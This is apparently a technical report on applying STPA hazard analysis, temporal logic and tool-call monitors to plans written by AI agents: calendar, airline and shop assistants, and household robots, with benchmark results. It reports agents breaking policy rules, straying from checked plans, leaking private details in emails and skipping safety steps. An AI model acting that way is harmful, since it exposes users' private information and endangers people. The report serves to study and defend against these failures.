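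### A command that comes two moments early

If the signal is on at moment 1, off at moment 2 and on again from moment 3 to moment 5, the doors open while the train is moving, two moments before the context begins. The plan still passes the newer "too early" rule, which checks only moment 2. The "provided" rule detects the fault, but only because somebody had separately listed "moving" as a dangerous context.

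A stricter rule is (¬ca U cv) ∨ G ¬ca, meaning that the controller doesn't give the command before the context first begins. This works for a plan with one evacuation. If the context comes twice, a command in between could be too late for the first occasion or too early for the second, and the trace doesn't show which. Petzold and von Hanxleden avoid this ambiguity by restricting the rule to a single moment.

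The controller that the method generates also can't include the "too early" rule, because it would need the next moment's context in advance. A program that checks a written plan can read that context from the next row of the table, but its answer is only as good as the prediction in that row.

### "Within N seconds"

The "too late" rule allows no delay at all, which few real systems could satisfy. LTL has no clock, but it can count moments. If each moment lasts one second, "within two seconds of the start of the context" becomes

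G((¬cv ∧ X cv) → X(ca ∨ X ca ∨ X X ca)).

The variant with the signal on at 4 and 5 fails the original rule and passes this one. The formula grows with the deadline, so at ten moments per second, a 30-second deadline takes 300 steps of X. Metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL, puts the time limit on the operator instead, so F[0,2] ca means "ca within two time units".

Either version requires a plan that includes times. In a plain list of steps, "moment 4" is only the fifth entry and could come a second or an hour after the entry before it, so a program can check the order of the steps but not a deadline. Someone also has to choose N, just as someone has to fill in the entries marked "TBD" in the Handbook's tables.

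### Two commands in the wrong order

The Handbook's third category includes commands in the wrong order, and none of the six rules covers this directly, because each contains only one command. Suppose the tunnel has a live rail. The plan needs another command, "cut the current", and the controller must give it before opening the doors. If the plan opens the doors at moment 3 and cuts the current at moment 4, it still passes all six rules. The missing rule has to name both commands:

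(¬open U cut) ∨ G ¬open.

An analyst could instead add the state of the rail to the context and use the "provided" rule to write G(live → ¬open). This version is safer because a command to cut the current can get lost, leaving the rail live. Both versions require someone to have thought of the rail.

Software agents often need such rules, for example when an email must follow a calendar update. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop assistant that must confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. In one test, an assistant supervised by another language model looked up an order and disclosed its details to someone it hadn't identified. The paper's own system, Agent-C, has a "before" rule that names both actions. The rule also requires that the identity check succeeded and that the order belongs to the person identified,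 since a check on another customer would satisfy a rule about sequence alone.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for an airline assistant. Before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have confirmed that the passenger hasn't yet flown. LTL can express "the same reservation" only with a separate statement for each reservation, so both groups use first-order logic, which can refer to individual actions and compare their data.

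### Checking plans that AI systems write

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks household plans written by language models against LTL rules such as "if the stove is on, someone must eventually turn it off". The plans cover 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Of the plans by Claude Opus 4.7, 91.9% broke no safety rule, and 87.7% were both safe and successful. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 89.9% and 86.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest safety rate, 96.5%, while three small open models scored below 6%.

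The same models did worse at writing the rules. When Zhan and colleagues gave them a safety requirement in English and asked for the LTL formula, Claude Opus 4.7 produced one equivalent to the reference formula in 76.4% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 71.4%. Nearly all the other formulas were grammatical but had a different meaning. A checking program can't detect this kind of mistake, because it checks the plan against whatever formula it is given.

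A plan also doesn't show every danger. It may include a step that puts a lit candle on a table, and only simulating the movements shows that the candle ends up next to paper. Zhan and colleagues run such simulations as a separate stage. They leave out rules with deadlines because the simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

A language model can also translate the plan itself. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 turn plans in English into a formal model and an LTL formula for the goal. They passed both to NuSMV, a *model checker*, which is a program that searches the possible runs of a model for one that breaks a formula. This method scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that penalizes both rejecting valid plans and accepting invalid ones, excluding the 6.87% of cases in which the translation was unusable. GPT-5 did better when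 it judged the plans directly, scoring 99.65%. Some of the formal models that passed also didn't fully reflect what the plan was meant to do. However, a person can inspect the model and the formula more easily than a bare verdict. The study tested whether plans reach their goals, and the results might differ for hazards.

### From a checked plan to a safe run

He and colleagues show that an agent can still break rules after its plan has passed a check. Their system, Soteria, checks each plan before the agent acts, and a monitor then checks every action again during the run. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed the first check. With the monitor off, the agent still broke at least one rule in 20% of the tasks, probably mostly because it departed from the plan. With Gemini 3 Flash, it did so in 42%. With the monitor on, there were no violations in 207 tasks, as expected,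 since the monitor blocks exactly what the researchers count as a violation.

Checking a plan in advance is still useful, because a monitor can block a wrong action but can't supply a missing one. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards, roughly G(write → F read). While the agent is running, it might still read the file later, but once the plan is complete, a program can detect that no read step follows the write.

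Checking a single fixed plan is easy because the program goes through the rows only once. It takes more work to allow for different contexts, such as a train that may stop in the tunnel or reach the next platform. The model then branches at each uncertainty, and a model checker explores the branches and reports any *counterexample*, a run that breaks the rule. The number of branches can grow as fast as the number of rows in a context table, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of checking becomes intractable for plans with long horizons and large vocabularies. The checker also misses any overshoot that nobody put into the model.

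Even in a workflow designed around model checking, people do much of this preparation. In *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015), analysts draw the control structure, choose the variables and decide which combinations are hazardous. System designers and analysts then build a model of the safe behaviour, and engineers match the names in the requirements to the names in the software. If "stopped" means a speed of zero in the rule but a speed below walking pace in the plan, the program can pass a plan that opens the doors while the train is still rolling.

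He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules and then went through the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks and produced 24 to 41 formulas per set. When they audited the results, they still found that some rules were wrongly encoded and others were missing.

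## A calendar agent: three tools checked step by step

The rules for the shop and airline assistants name actions and specify what must come first. An agent can follow rules of this kind and still do harm through what it writes. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a calendar agent, a program that uses a language model to resolve clashes whenever its user edits the calendar. It has three tools:

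- *list_events* returns all events with their details.
- *update_event* changes the details of one event.
- *send_email* sends an email to an address.

In the example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to their calendar, from noon to 1 p.m. the next day, when they already have a noon work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent's email about the change then reveals the appointment to colleagues, without any attacker being involved. Doshi and colleagues invented the case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often agents make this mistake.

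The user had approved the new time, but nobody had asked them about the text of the email.

### Three steps in four columns

The plan and the table below are the author's own. Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by another route and never use the four categories. The plan has three steps: list tomorrow's events, move the meeting with Bob to 3 p.m., and email Bob the new time. The hazards are:

- H-1: someone receives private information that they have no right to see.
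- H-2: an attendee has the wrong time for a meeting.
- H-3: the calendar has an important event missing or at an unsuitable time.

| Step | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List events | The agent moves the meeting onto another event (H-3) | The agent has private details at hand when it writes the email (H-1) | So early that the calendar changes again before step 2 (H-3) | N/A |
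| 2. Move the meeting | The email announces a move that never happened (H-2) | The meeting can't move, or the agent picks the wrong event or hour (H-3) | Before the user has agreed (H-3) | N/A |
| 3. Email Bob | Bob turns up at noon (H-2) | The text includes details of the appointment (H-1) | Before the calendar has confirmed the change (H-2); after Bob has set out (H-2) | N/A |

Two of the entries for the email are easy to find from the plan alone. If the agent skips step 3, Bob will be left waiting at noon. The order of the steps is also visible, although the plan should specify that the agent waits for the calendar's reply, because an update can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four categories to a hazard analysis tool built on a language model and lists a similar fault, in which the tool emails a report while validation errors are still unresolved.

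The leak is harder to find because the instruction "Email Bob the new time" is harmless, and the email hasn't been written yet when the reviewer reads the plan.

The last column is empty because all three calls are discrete, so the reviewer should look for the commands that end their effects. The meeting stays at 3 p.m. until another *update_event* moves it, so if the user cancels the appointment an hour later, Bob's afternoon stays disrupted for no reason. No command ends the effect of an email, since the agent has no tool for recalling one.

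The column is also empty because of how the plan divides the work. Doshi and colleagues mention that such an agent may negotiate over email. If the planner had written "agree on a new time with Bob" as a single step, it would last for a while and could stop too soon, for example if the agent treated "3 might work" as a yes.

### Timing and duration in other AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They report that the stage with the four categories needed only "minimal modification". The analysts had to interpret timing and duration carefully, because whether a command came too late often depended more on the people and organisations around the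 system than on a technical sequence.

For the image generators, one team specifies what the filters must remove from the training data and another team builds the dataset. The specification comes too late if the second team has already gone ahead with old filters. Similarly, an email to Bob comes too late if he has already arranged his day around noon. A fixed time limit after step 2 wouldn't capture this.

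In the insulin system, the analysts treated "set the amount" and "set the time of delivery" as two separate commands. A command can therefore contain the wrong delivery time even if it was issued at the right moment. Similarly, if the calendar agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m. when Bob is free only at 4, the command contains the wrong value, so the error belongs under "given" even though it concerns a time.

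Rismani and colleagues' guideline for practitioners includes two worked tables. One covers a filter that removes outliers from training data, and it has an entry in every column. The filter can run in the wrong order, before anyone has dealt with missing values, or it can keep removing data for as long as the system is in use. If an engineer ran the filter only once, the last column would probably be empty.

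The other table concerns a judge who enters data into COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The table lists both timing and duration as "Not applicable". The timing entry is doubtful, since a judge could enter a criminal record before a correction to it arrives.

The guideline is also inconsistent about commands with wrong content. Its definitions put an incorrect command under "providing", as the Handbook does, but its questions for analysts put it under "not providing". Two reviewers who followed the guideline could therefore record the calendar leak in different columns.

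Rismani and colleagues group the unsafe commands they found into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and coordination failures between teams. None of their three systems was an agent like the calendar agent, so their finding supports using the four STPA categories on AI systems in general but only indirectly supports using them on an agent's plan.

### From values to specifications

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other attendees are indirect ones. The analysts list what each stakeholder values and define a loss for each value. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and attendees value timely communication, so hearing late about a change is a loss. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write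 requirements.

For the calendar agent, they arrive at two:

- REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential details of the event (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

These correspond to the "given" and "withheld" entries for step 3. The "withheld" entry depends on the losses including Bob's interests, which is more likely when the analysis starts from stakeholders. The four questions also cover problems that the two requirements don't, such as an outdated list of events or a move that the user hasn't agreed to.

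A program can't check words like "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification. SPEC1 treats all details of an event as private from anyone who isn't attending it. Information derived from other information is at least as private as its source, users may confirm privacy labels, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. SPEC2 requires each *update_event* call to be "directly followed by" one email to every attendee.

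SPEC1 replaces a judgement about what is sensitive with the attendee lists already in the calendar. This makes it stricter than REQ1. For example, the time of an office party counts as private from the one colleague who isn't on the attendee list.

SPEC2 is a rule about sequence, written G(update → X email) in the temporal logic of the last section when Bob is the only other attendee. It refers to the call to *update_event* but not to the call's result. If the calendar rejects the change, the rule still requires an email announcing the change. An agent also passes if it sends the email without waiting for the calendar's reply, so neither specification excludes the timing fault in the third row of the table. A rule that excludes this fault has to refer to completed calls. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that could support such a rule, because it records each call's completion and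 return value before it checks the next call.

### Four tiers of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept each tool call and check it before it runs. They sort the possible responses into four tiers. The right-hand column of this table, which matches the tiers to the STPA categories, is again the author's own:

| Tier | Example from the calendar agent | Matching category |
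|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: refuse automatically | Private data may not flow into an email | Given |
| Mustlist: require | One email to each attendee after every update | Withheld; also wrong order, because the email has to follow directly |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary | None, since the call is harmless in this respect |
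| Confirmation: ask the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information | Given, where the software can't determine the context |

The blocklist holds contexts where giving a command is hazardous (Thomas's HP function), and the mustlist holds contexts where withholding it is hazardous (his HNP function). The allowlist holds contexts where neither is hazardous. Confirmation is for contexts that depend on something only the user knows, and it resembles the value "unknown" in Thomas's train tables. Timing has no tier, so a timing rule must be written as a prohibition or a requirement, and duration isn't mentioned.

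The word "first" in the allowlist example means that a second email about the same update isn't automatically allowed. This helps against the retry problem that Thomas raised with his category of repeated commands.

One call can also fall under several tiers at once. The email to Bob is on the mustlist because he needs to hear about the change, and on the allowlist because nobody has to confirm that it is necessary. If it mentions the appointment, it is also on the blocklist. A reviewer who marks "email Bob" as required has checked it only against the mustlist.

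Doshi and colleagues suggest several policies of varying strictness. The most cautious one blocks *send_email* after any call to *list_events*, so that no private details can get into an email. This policy conflicts with SPEC2 in the three-step plan, because the agent lists the events to find the clash and then makes an update that requires an email, which the policy blocks. Thomas's conflict check would flag this context, because sending the email and withholding it are both violations. As with the burning train, the solution is to change an earlier step. Doshi and colleagues suggest, for example, that the agent mask unrelated events before it writes the email. Developers who accept more risk could instead allow emails that follow an approved template, or require confirmation only for recipients outside the company. The second option also spares users frequent confirmation requests, which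 people learn to approve without reading.

### Harm in the content of a step

The leaking email is the right kind of action, sent to the right person at the right time. The harm depends on where some of its text came from. A reviewer can record this in the Handbook's pattern: "The agent provides *send_email* when the text draws on an event that the recipient does not attend [H-1]". The category is "given", and the context includes the origin of the data. If the context contains only facts about the calendar and the time, the safe email and the leaking one have identical entries.

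Checking the wording is less reliable. Doshi and colleagues point out that a language model that screens outgoing emails might not recognise an appointment title as sensitive, or might block harmless text. "Lunch with Dana", for instance, could be a job interview with a competitor. Whether the text is harmful also depends on who reads it, since the clinic already has the appointment details and Bob doesn't.

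Rules about the origin and destination of data belong to *information flow control*, a long-established technique in computer security. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything made from several pieces gets a label at least as strict as theirs. Suppose the label is the set of people who may see the data:

- appointment: {user}
- meeting: {user, Bob}
- email that draws on both: {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

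Bob isn't in the last set, so the software blocks the email. An email that draws only on the meeting has the label {user, Bob}, so the software allows it. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent system with labels of this kind, which combine a permitted audience with a level of trust. A separate log records past events, so a tool's preconditions can refer to both the data and the history.

Deciding what an email draws on is difficult. The results of *list_events* go into the language model's working text and can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Treating all of that later text as derived from the appointment would prevent the agent from ever emailing Bob. Counting only the sentences that use the appointment would avoid this, but someone has to identify them, and Doshi and colleagues note that existing methods for this often rely on unreliable inference.

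Even a perfect answer would leave a problem with the email's legitimate content. The agent proposed 3 p.m. because the user has an appointment at noon, so the new time derives from private information. Under a literal reading of SPEC1, Bob must not be told it. Some step has to release it, and the user's agreement to the new time could serve as that step if the software recorded it as permission to tell Bob the time and nothing else about the appointment.

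The first step, listing events, harms nobody by itself, but it gives the agent private data that a later step could send out. The reviewer can't inspect an email that hasn't been written yet, but they can attach a condition to step 3, for example that the email contains only the meeting's title and its old and new times.

### A model in Alloy

To test whether such policies could work, Doshi and colleagues built a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in first-order logic. The model contains execution steps, the tools, and the messages that pass between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The *send_email* tool takes an address, a title and content, and it must not receive unrelated private information unless a step has explicitly released that information. The condition *private_leak* is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Safeguards such as user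 confirmation are steps that must appear at particular points in the sequence.

Alloy's analysis program then searches all sequences up to a fixed size for one that leaks private data. Without the policies, it quickly found counterexamples, including one that put private data in an email to an outsider. With the policies, it found none, and useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants.

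The search covers only sequences within its bound, which Doshi and colleagues don't report, so a longer sequence could still cause a leak. The model's labels are also correct by construction. For real software, Doshi and colleagues propose that the tools supply the labels. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which descriptions of what a tool does are sparse and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require each tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A policy could then block "private" data from reaching a tool that writes to the outside, and ask the user when the label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels of its own tools, but a stranger's tool could carry false ones.

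At that stage there was no working system. The program that would intercept real tool calls was among the group's future plans.

### Checks on real tool calls

Several members of the group have since tested checks on running agents. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put ordinary program code around the tools of three simulated assistants, one each for airline bookings, a car and medical records. The code rejects any call that breaks a rule and returns an explanation to the agent. The researchers did not build the four tiers.

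They first examined which rules such code could enforce. It could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Simple measures, such as comparing a call's arguments with a database or asking the user for confirmation, were enough for 88 of these. The other five needed temporal logic or information flow control.

Both of the calendar agent's specifications belong to these two rarer kinds. One explanation is that most rules for an airline assistant concern a single call and a single record, such as whether the passenger has already flown, while the calendar agent handles information about several people with different rights to see it. Another is that few people think to write rules about where data comes from. Hong and colleagues caution that the requirements in such tests may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs.

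For the medical assistant, they also used an automated STPA tool, which ran on GPT-5 and produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random 4% of these, had a language model merge them, sampled again, and ended up with 38 requirements. This suited a study that needed an unbiased sample. A hospital couldn't do this, because discarding most findings at random defeats the purpose of a hazard analysis. Somebody would have to sort through thousands of entries to find the ones that matter.

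The agents then ran with and without the checks, with the rules in their instructions both times. Without the checks, they broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The lowest rate was for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, where the older GPT-4o reached 52%. The highest was on medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better. With the checks, the rate was zero because they blocked any call that would break an enforceable rule. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks, and significantly more in the car (72% instead of 59%), possibly because each rejected call came with a reason and the agent could try something else.

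Most of the rules that code couldn't enforce required interpretation. For example, an airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it depends on what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing such a rule with a cruder one that a program can check, such as blocking compensation until the customer has typed the word "compensation". SPEC1 similarly uses attendance in place of sensitivity.

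Many tools also had to change before a check was possible. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number. The checked version also takes the customer's identity, so the code can compare it with the name on the ticket. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed extra arguments of this kind, because the original call lacked the context needed to judge whether it was safe.

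The corresponding argument for *send_email* would be a list of the events that the text draws on. Software outside the agent has to keep this list, because an agent that mentions the appointment by mistake could just as easily leave it off. Ntousakis (2026) takes this approach in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, with a gateway that intercepts every MCP tool call and applies information flow rules based on annotations. Doshi and colleagues had planned a similar program.

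## Household robots: the safety step that the plan leaves out

If the airline or medical assistant left out a required tool call, the checks around its tools had nothing to reject. A household robot that leaves out a step in the same way can leave a burner on.

In many experimental household robots, a language model writes the steps and a separate controller turns each step into movements. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can go to the table and leave the knife there, which takes two steps. Putting the knife in a drawer takes four, because the robot also has to open and close the drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, and every step in the shorter one is ordinary. Across the paper's 12,279 tasks, the safe plan typically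 has one more action than the unsafe one.

### Precautions before and after a risky step

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *IS-Bench*, a set of 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks in a physics simulator. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes in camera images as well as text. It chooses one action at a time from 18 skills, such as opening, wiping and switching off, and gets new images after each action. The researchers added some of the hazards, for example by putting a bottle of oil on a stove.

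Each risk has a safety condition and a trigger, the risky action that makes the condition apply. For a *pre-caution* (24.2% of the risks), the condition must hold before the trigger. For example, the area around a burner must be clear of flammable objects when the robot turns it on. For a *post-caution* (75.8%), the robot must meet the condition afterwards, for example by turning the burner off. The scoring program checks pre-cautions in the state just before the trigger, and checks post-cautions by searching for a later action that meets the condition. A run is a safe success if the robot completes the task and meets every condition it triggered.

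Checking only the final state would miss steps done in the wrong order. If a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, the apple still ends up on a clean plate. In the 2026 conference version, Lu and colleagues add that a final check can't show whether a fire started because the robot left something flammable by the burner or because it left the burner on.

### Cooking a chorizo in twelve steps

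One of Lu and colleagues' example tasks is cooking a chorizo from the refrigerator in a frying pan. The plan below uses only their robot's skills, but the steps, the hazards and the cloth next to the burner were invented for this report. The chorizo starts frozen.

- H-1: food, fat or something near the stove overheats or catches fire.
- H-2: someone gets food that could make them ill.
- H-3: a door hits someone, or someone walks into it.

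| Step | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the refrigerator | – | – | Long before step 2, so the food inside warms up (H-2) | N/A; step 3 ends the effect |
| 2. Put the chorizo on a plate | – | The chorizo has gone off, or the plate is dirty (H-2) | – | N/A |
| 3. Close the refrigerator | Food warms up (H-2); someone walks into the door (H-3) | – | Late: the same | N/A |
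| 4. Wait for the chorizo to thaw | The middle is raw when the outside is done (H-2) | – | After the chorizo is in the hot pan (H-2) | Too short: frozen middle; too long: bacteria multiply (H-2) |
| 5. Move the cloth to the table | The cloth catches fire after step 10 (H-1) | The robot puts it on something hot (H-1) | After step 10 (H-1) | N/A |
| 6. Open the cabinet | – | Someone's head is in the way (H-3) | – | N/A; step 8 ends the effect |
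| 7. Put the frying pan on the burner | The chorizo lands on the bare burner (H-1) | The pan is dirty (H-2) | After step 9 (H-1) | N/A |
| 8. Close the cabinet | Someone walks into the door (H-3) | Someone's hand is in the way (H-3) | Late: the same as withheld | N/A |
| 9. Put the chorizo in the pan | The empty pan overheats (H-1) | The chorizo is still in its plastic wrapper (H-1) | Long after step 10 (H-1) | N/A |
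| 10. Turn the burner on | Someone eats the chorizo raw (H-2) | It is the wrong burner (H-1) | Before step 5 (H-1) | N/A; step 12 ends the effect |
| 11. Wait until the chorizo is cooked | It is still raw at step 12 (H-2) | – | Before step 10 (H-2) | Too short: raw (H-2); too long: it burns (H-1) |
| 12. Turn the burner off | The pan overheats (H-1) | – | Early: raw food (H-2); late: burnt food or hot fat (H-1) | N/A |

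The plan is sound if the robot carries it out as written. Three small changes make it dangerous.

Suppose first that the planner leaves out step 12. The table then loses its last row, and with it the warning about the overheating pan, but each of the eleven remaining steps is still acceptable. The only sign of the problem is the note in row 10 that another step has to end the effect. A reviewer who wrote just "N/A" there would approve the plan. IS-Bench's scoring detects the omission because turning on the burner triggers a post-caution.

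Suppose the robot moves the cloth after turning on the burner. The plan has the same twelve steps and leaves the kitchen in the same final state, but the cloth lies next to a lit burner for a while. The scoring also detects this error because it checks for flammable objects just before the burner goes on.

In the third variant, the robot serves the cooked chorizo, carries the plate to the table and puts the leftovers away before it turns off the burner, so the pan of hot fat stays on the heat the whole time. The table lists this fault as turning the burner off too late, rather than leaving it on too long, because "on" and "off" are discrete commands. The run would pass under the scoring rules that Lu and colleagues describe, because a later action did turn the burner off. Their condition works like the formula G(on → F off), in which F means "eventually" and sets no time limit. Zhang and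 colleagues note that their model of planning can't represent continuous dynamics, which would include a pan heating up. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot won't leave things on too long.

### How often models take the precautions

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models with three kinds of safety prompt. The first was a general reminder to consider hazards. The second told the model to name the risks before it planned, and the third gave it the exact safety conditions for the task. These are the results from June 2025 for three of the stronger models, in percent:

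| Model | Prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Pre-cautions met | Post-cautions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| | Name the risks first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| | Conditions given | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| | Name the risks first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
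| | Conditions given | 66.2 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 89.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General reminder | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |
| | Name the risks first | 56.3 | 33.8 | 51.7 | 82.7 |
| | Conditions given | 83.8 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 86.2 |

With only a general reminder, the models usually made things safe after acting but missed most of the precautions needed beforehand. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what to switch off from its list of past actions, but has to notice a hazard such as the oil bottle in the images. Naming the risks first raised the share of precautions met by an average of 19.3 percentage points across all 16 models. GPT-4o, however, completed no more tasks safely, because it also completed far fewer tasks overall.

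The models did best when they had the exact conditions, and they could mostly take a precaution once someone pointed it out. But the conditions came from people who knew where the hazards were, and nobody has such a list for a real kitchen. The last two columns also count only conditions that a run triggered, so a robot that does very little can score well. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, given the conditions, met 100% of its pre-cautions while completing 1.8% of the tasks.

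In *SafeRelBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026. In 248 of their 507 tasks, the danger comes from how objects are arranged, with one resting on, inside or close to another. The robot must again meet a safety condition before the risky action. When given a general safety reminder, GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks but only 40% safely, averaged over the three arrangements. The corresponding figures were 70% and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 58% and 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks differ from those in IS-Bench, so the two sets of scores don't show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026.

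The tasks with stacked objects test order most clearly, because the upper object can fall if the robot moves the lower one first. GPT-5.4 completed 79% of these tasks, but only 49% safely. In control tasks without this arrangement, the figures were 94% and 93%. In tasks where the danger came from putting one object inside another, GPT-5.4 was safe and successful 34% of the time, compared with only 3% in the controls. Yang and colleagues explain that those controls contain other difficult hazards, so they can't be used to measure how much of the danger comes from the containers.

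The group also tried more detailed safety prompts for the tasks with stacked objects. The prompts helped some models, but others became more cautious and finished fewer tasks.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) tests even newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a real two-armed robot. Its safety test measures how often the models refuse four unsafe instructions. A model could refuse all four and still leave a safety step out of its plan, such as turning off the stove.

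### 360 questions instead of 12

For each row of the chorizo table, the reviewer asked whether withholding the step would be hazardous. The answers are useful if the robot might skip a step while carrying out the plan. They don't show whether a step is missing from the plan itself, because the table lists only the steps the planner included. To find an omission, the reviewer has to ask about actions that aren't in the plan.

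Suppose the robot has 30 available actions, each a skill applied to a particular object, such as turning off the left burner. After each of the plan's 12 steps, the reviewer asks, for each action, whether not doing it now would be hazardous. That makes 12 × 30 = 360 questions, compared with 12 for the listed steps alone. In general, a plan with *n* steps and *m* available actions needs *n* × *m* questions just for the first of the four categories.

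Thirty actions is a small number for a kitchen. The simulated homes in *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) contain 96 objects on average, and the tasks need about 22 steps. Even with one action per object, a reviewer would have 22 × 96 = 2,112 questions to answer.

Nearly all the answers would be "no", and a person would probably stop paying attention long before reaching the one that matters. Planners also do worse when given a long list of actions. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, and the share of safe, workable plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models.

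The list of available actions can be incomplete too. One of the safety principles in IS-Bench is to unplug an appliance before moving it, but unplugging is not among the 18 skills. In the laboratory and kitchen tasks of *SayDo* (2026), the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In one, the robot spilled a culture during an earlier task and should stop and report it. A reviewer whose list contains only physical actions would not check whether the robot should have told someone.

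### Ways to ask fewer questions

The reviewer can start from the hazards and ask, at each point in the plan, whether each hazard could be present and, if so, which step removes it. With three hazards and 12 points, this takes 36 questions instead of the original 360, but they are harder because the reviewer has to predict the state of the whole kitchen at each point. The reviewer can also find dangers that no step in the plan created, such as a second burner that someone left on at breakfast. Farag and colleagues list hazards similarly. For heating a slice of potato in a microwave, they list six that can arise during the task, such as a metal spoon in the microwave, and five that can remain afterwards, including a stove burner left on, although the task doesn't need a stove.

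A list of required precautions makes this easier. IS-Bench has 30 safety principles, most of which have a trigger, so the reviewer only needs to look up the principles that the listed steps trigger. For example, if the robot opens the cabinet, it must close it again. For the chorizo plan, this leaves the reviewer with fewer than ten questions.

How well this works depends on the triggers. Nine of the 30 principles have no trigger, including the one about storing sharp tools securely after use. Others have triggers that are too narrow. For example, the principle that frozen food should thaw before cooking applies only when the robot turns on a microwave or an oven. Lu and colleagues apply it to a frying pan in their chorizo example, but a reviewer who followed the trigger literally would not ask about thawing.

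Zhang and colleagues' model suggests another shortcut. It keeps a danger count, *d*, which changes when a risky action happens in a dangerous context:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the danger that step *i* adds. It can be negative if the step removes a danger, and the count can start above zero if a danger already exists. A reviewer can keep a similar count of things left open or on, adding one when a step opens or switches on something that the robot must later close or switch off, and subtracting one when a step does so. For the chorizo plan, the count after each step is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Without step 12, it ends at 1, so the reviewer knows that something is still on or open.

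This takes only 12 entries, but it doesn't detect the misplaced cloth or the late switch-off, because both plans still end at zero. The reviewer needs to check separately what is near the burner when it goes on and how long it stays on.

"Must" rules can cover both. One could require the cloth to be off the stove whenever a burner is on, and another could require the burner to be turned off within two minutes of the food being cooked. A program can then check every rule at every point in the plan, so the number of questions hardly matters. However, the program still won't catch an omission that no rule covers.

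### Omissions compared with wrong actions

None of these benchmarks shows whether omissions are more or less common than wrongly given actions, partly because the same fault often fits both descriptions. If the robot turns on the burner next to the cloth, it has given the command "burner on" in the wrong context and has also failed to move the cloth in time. In IS-Bench, a missed pre-caution can mean that the robot took the precaution too late or never took it. Zhang and colleagues record danger only when the robot acts. In one of their examples, a robot adds salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is, and they record the missing check as a dangerous use of salt.

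Missed post-cautions are closer to pure omissions, because no later step in the run met the condition. With the general reminder in June 2025, GPT-4o missed 18.5% of the post-cautions it triggered and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 9.5%. Both missed far more pre-cautions (83.3% and 69.7%), but an unknown share of those were steps taken in the wrong order rather than left out.

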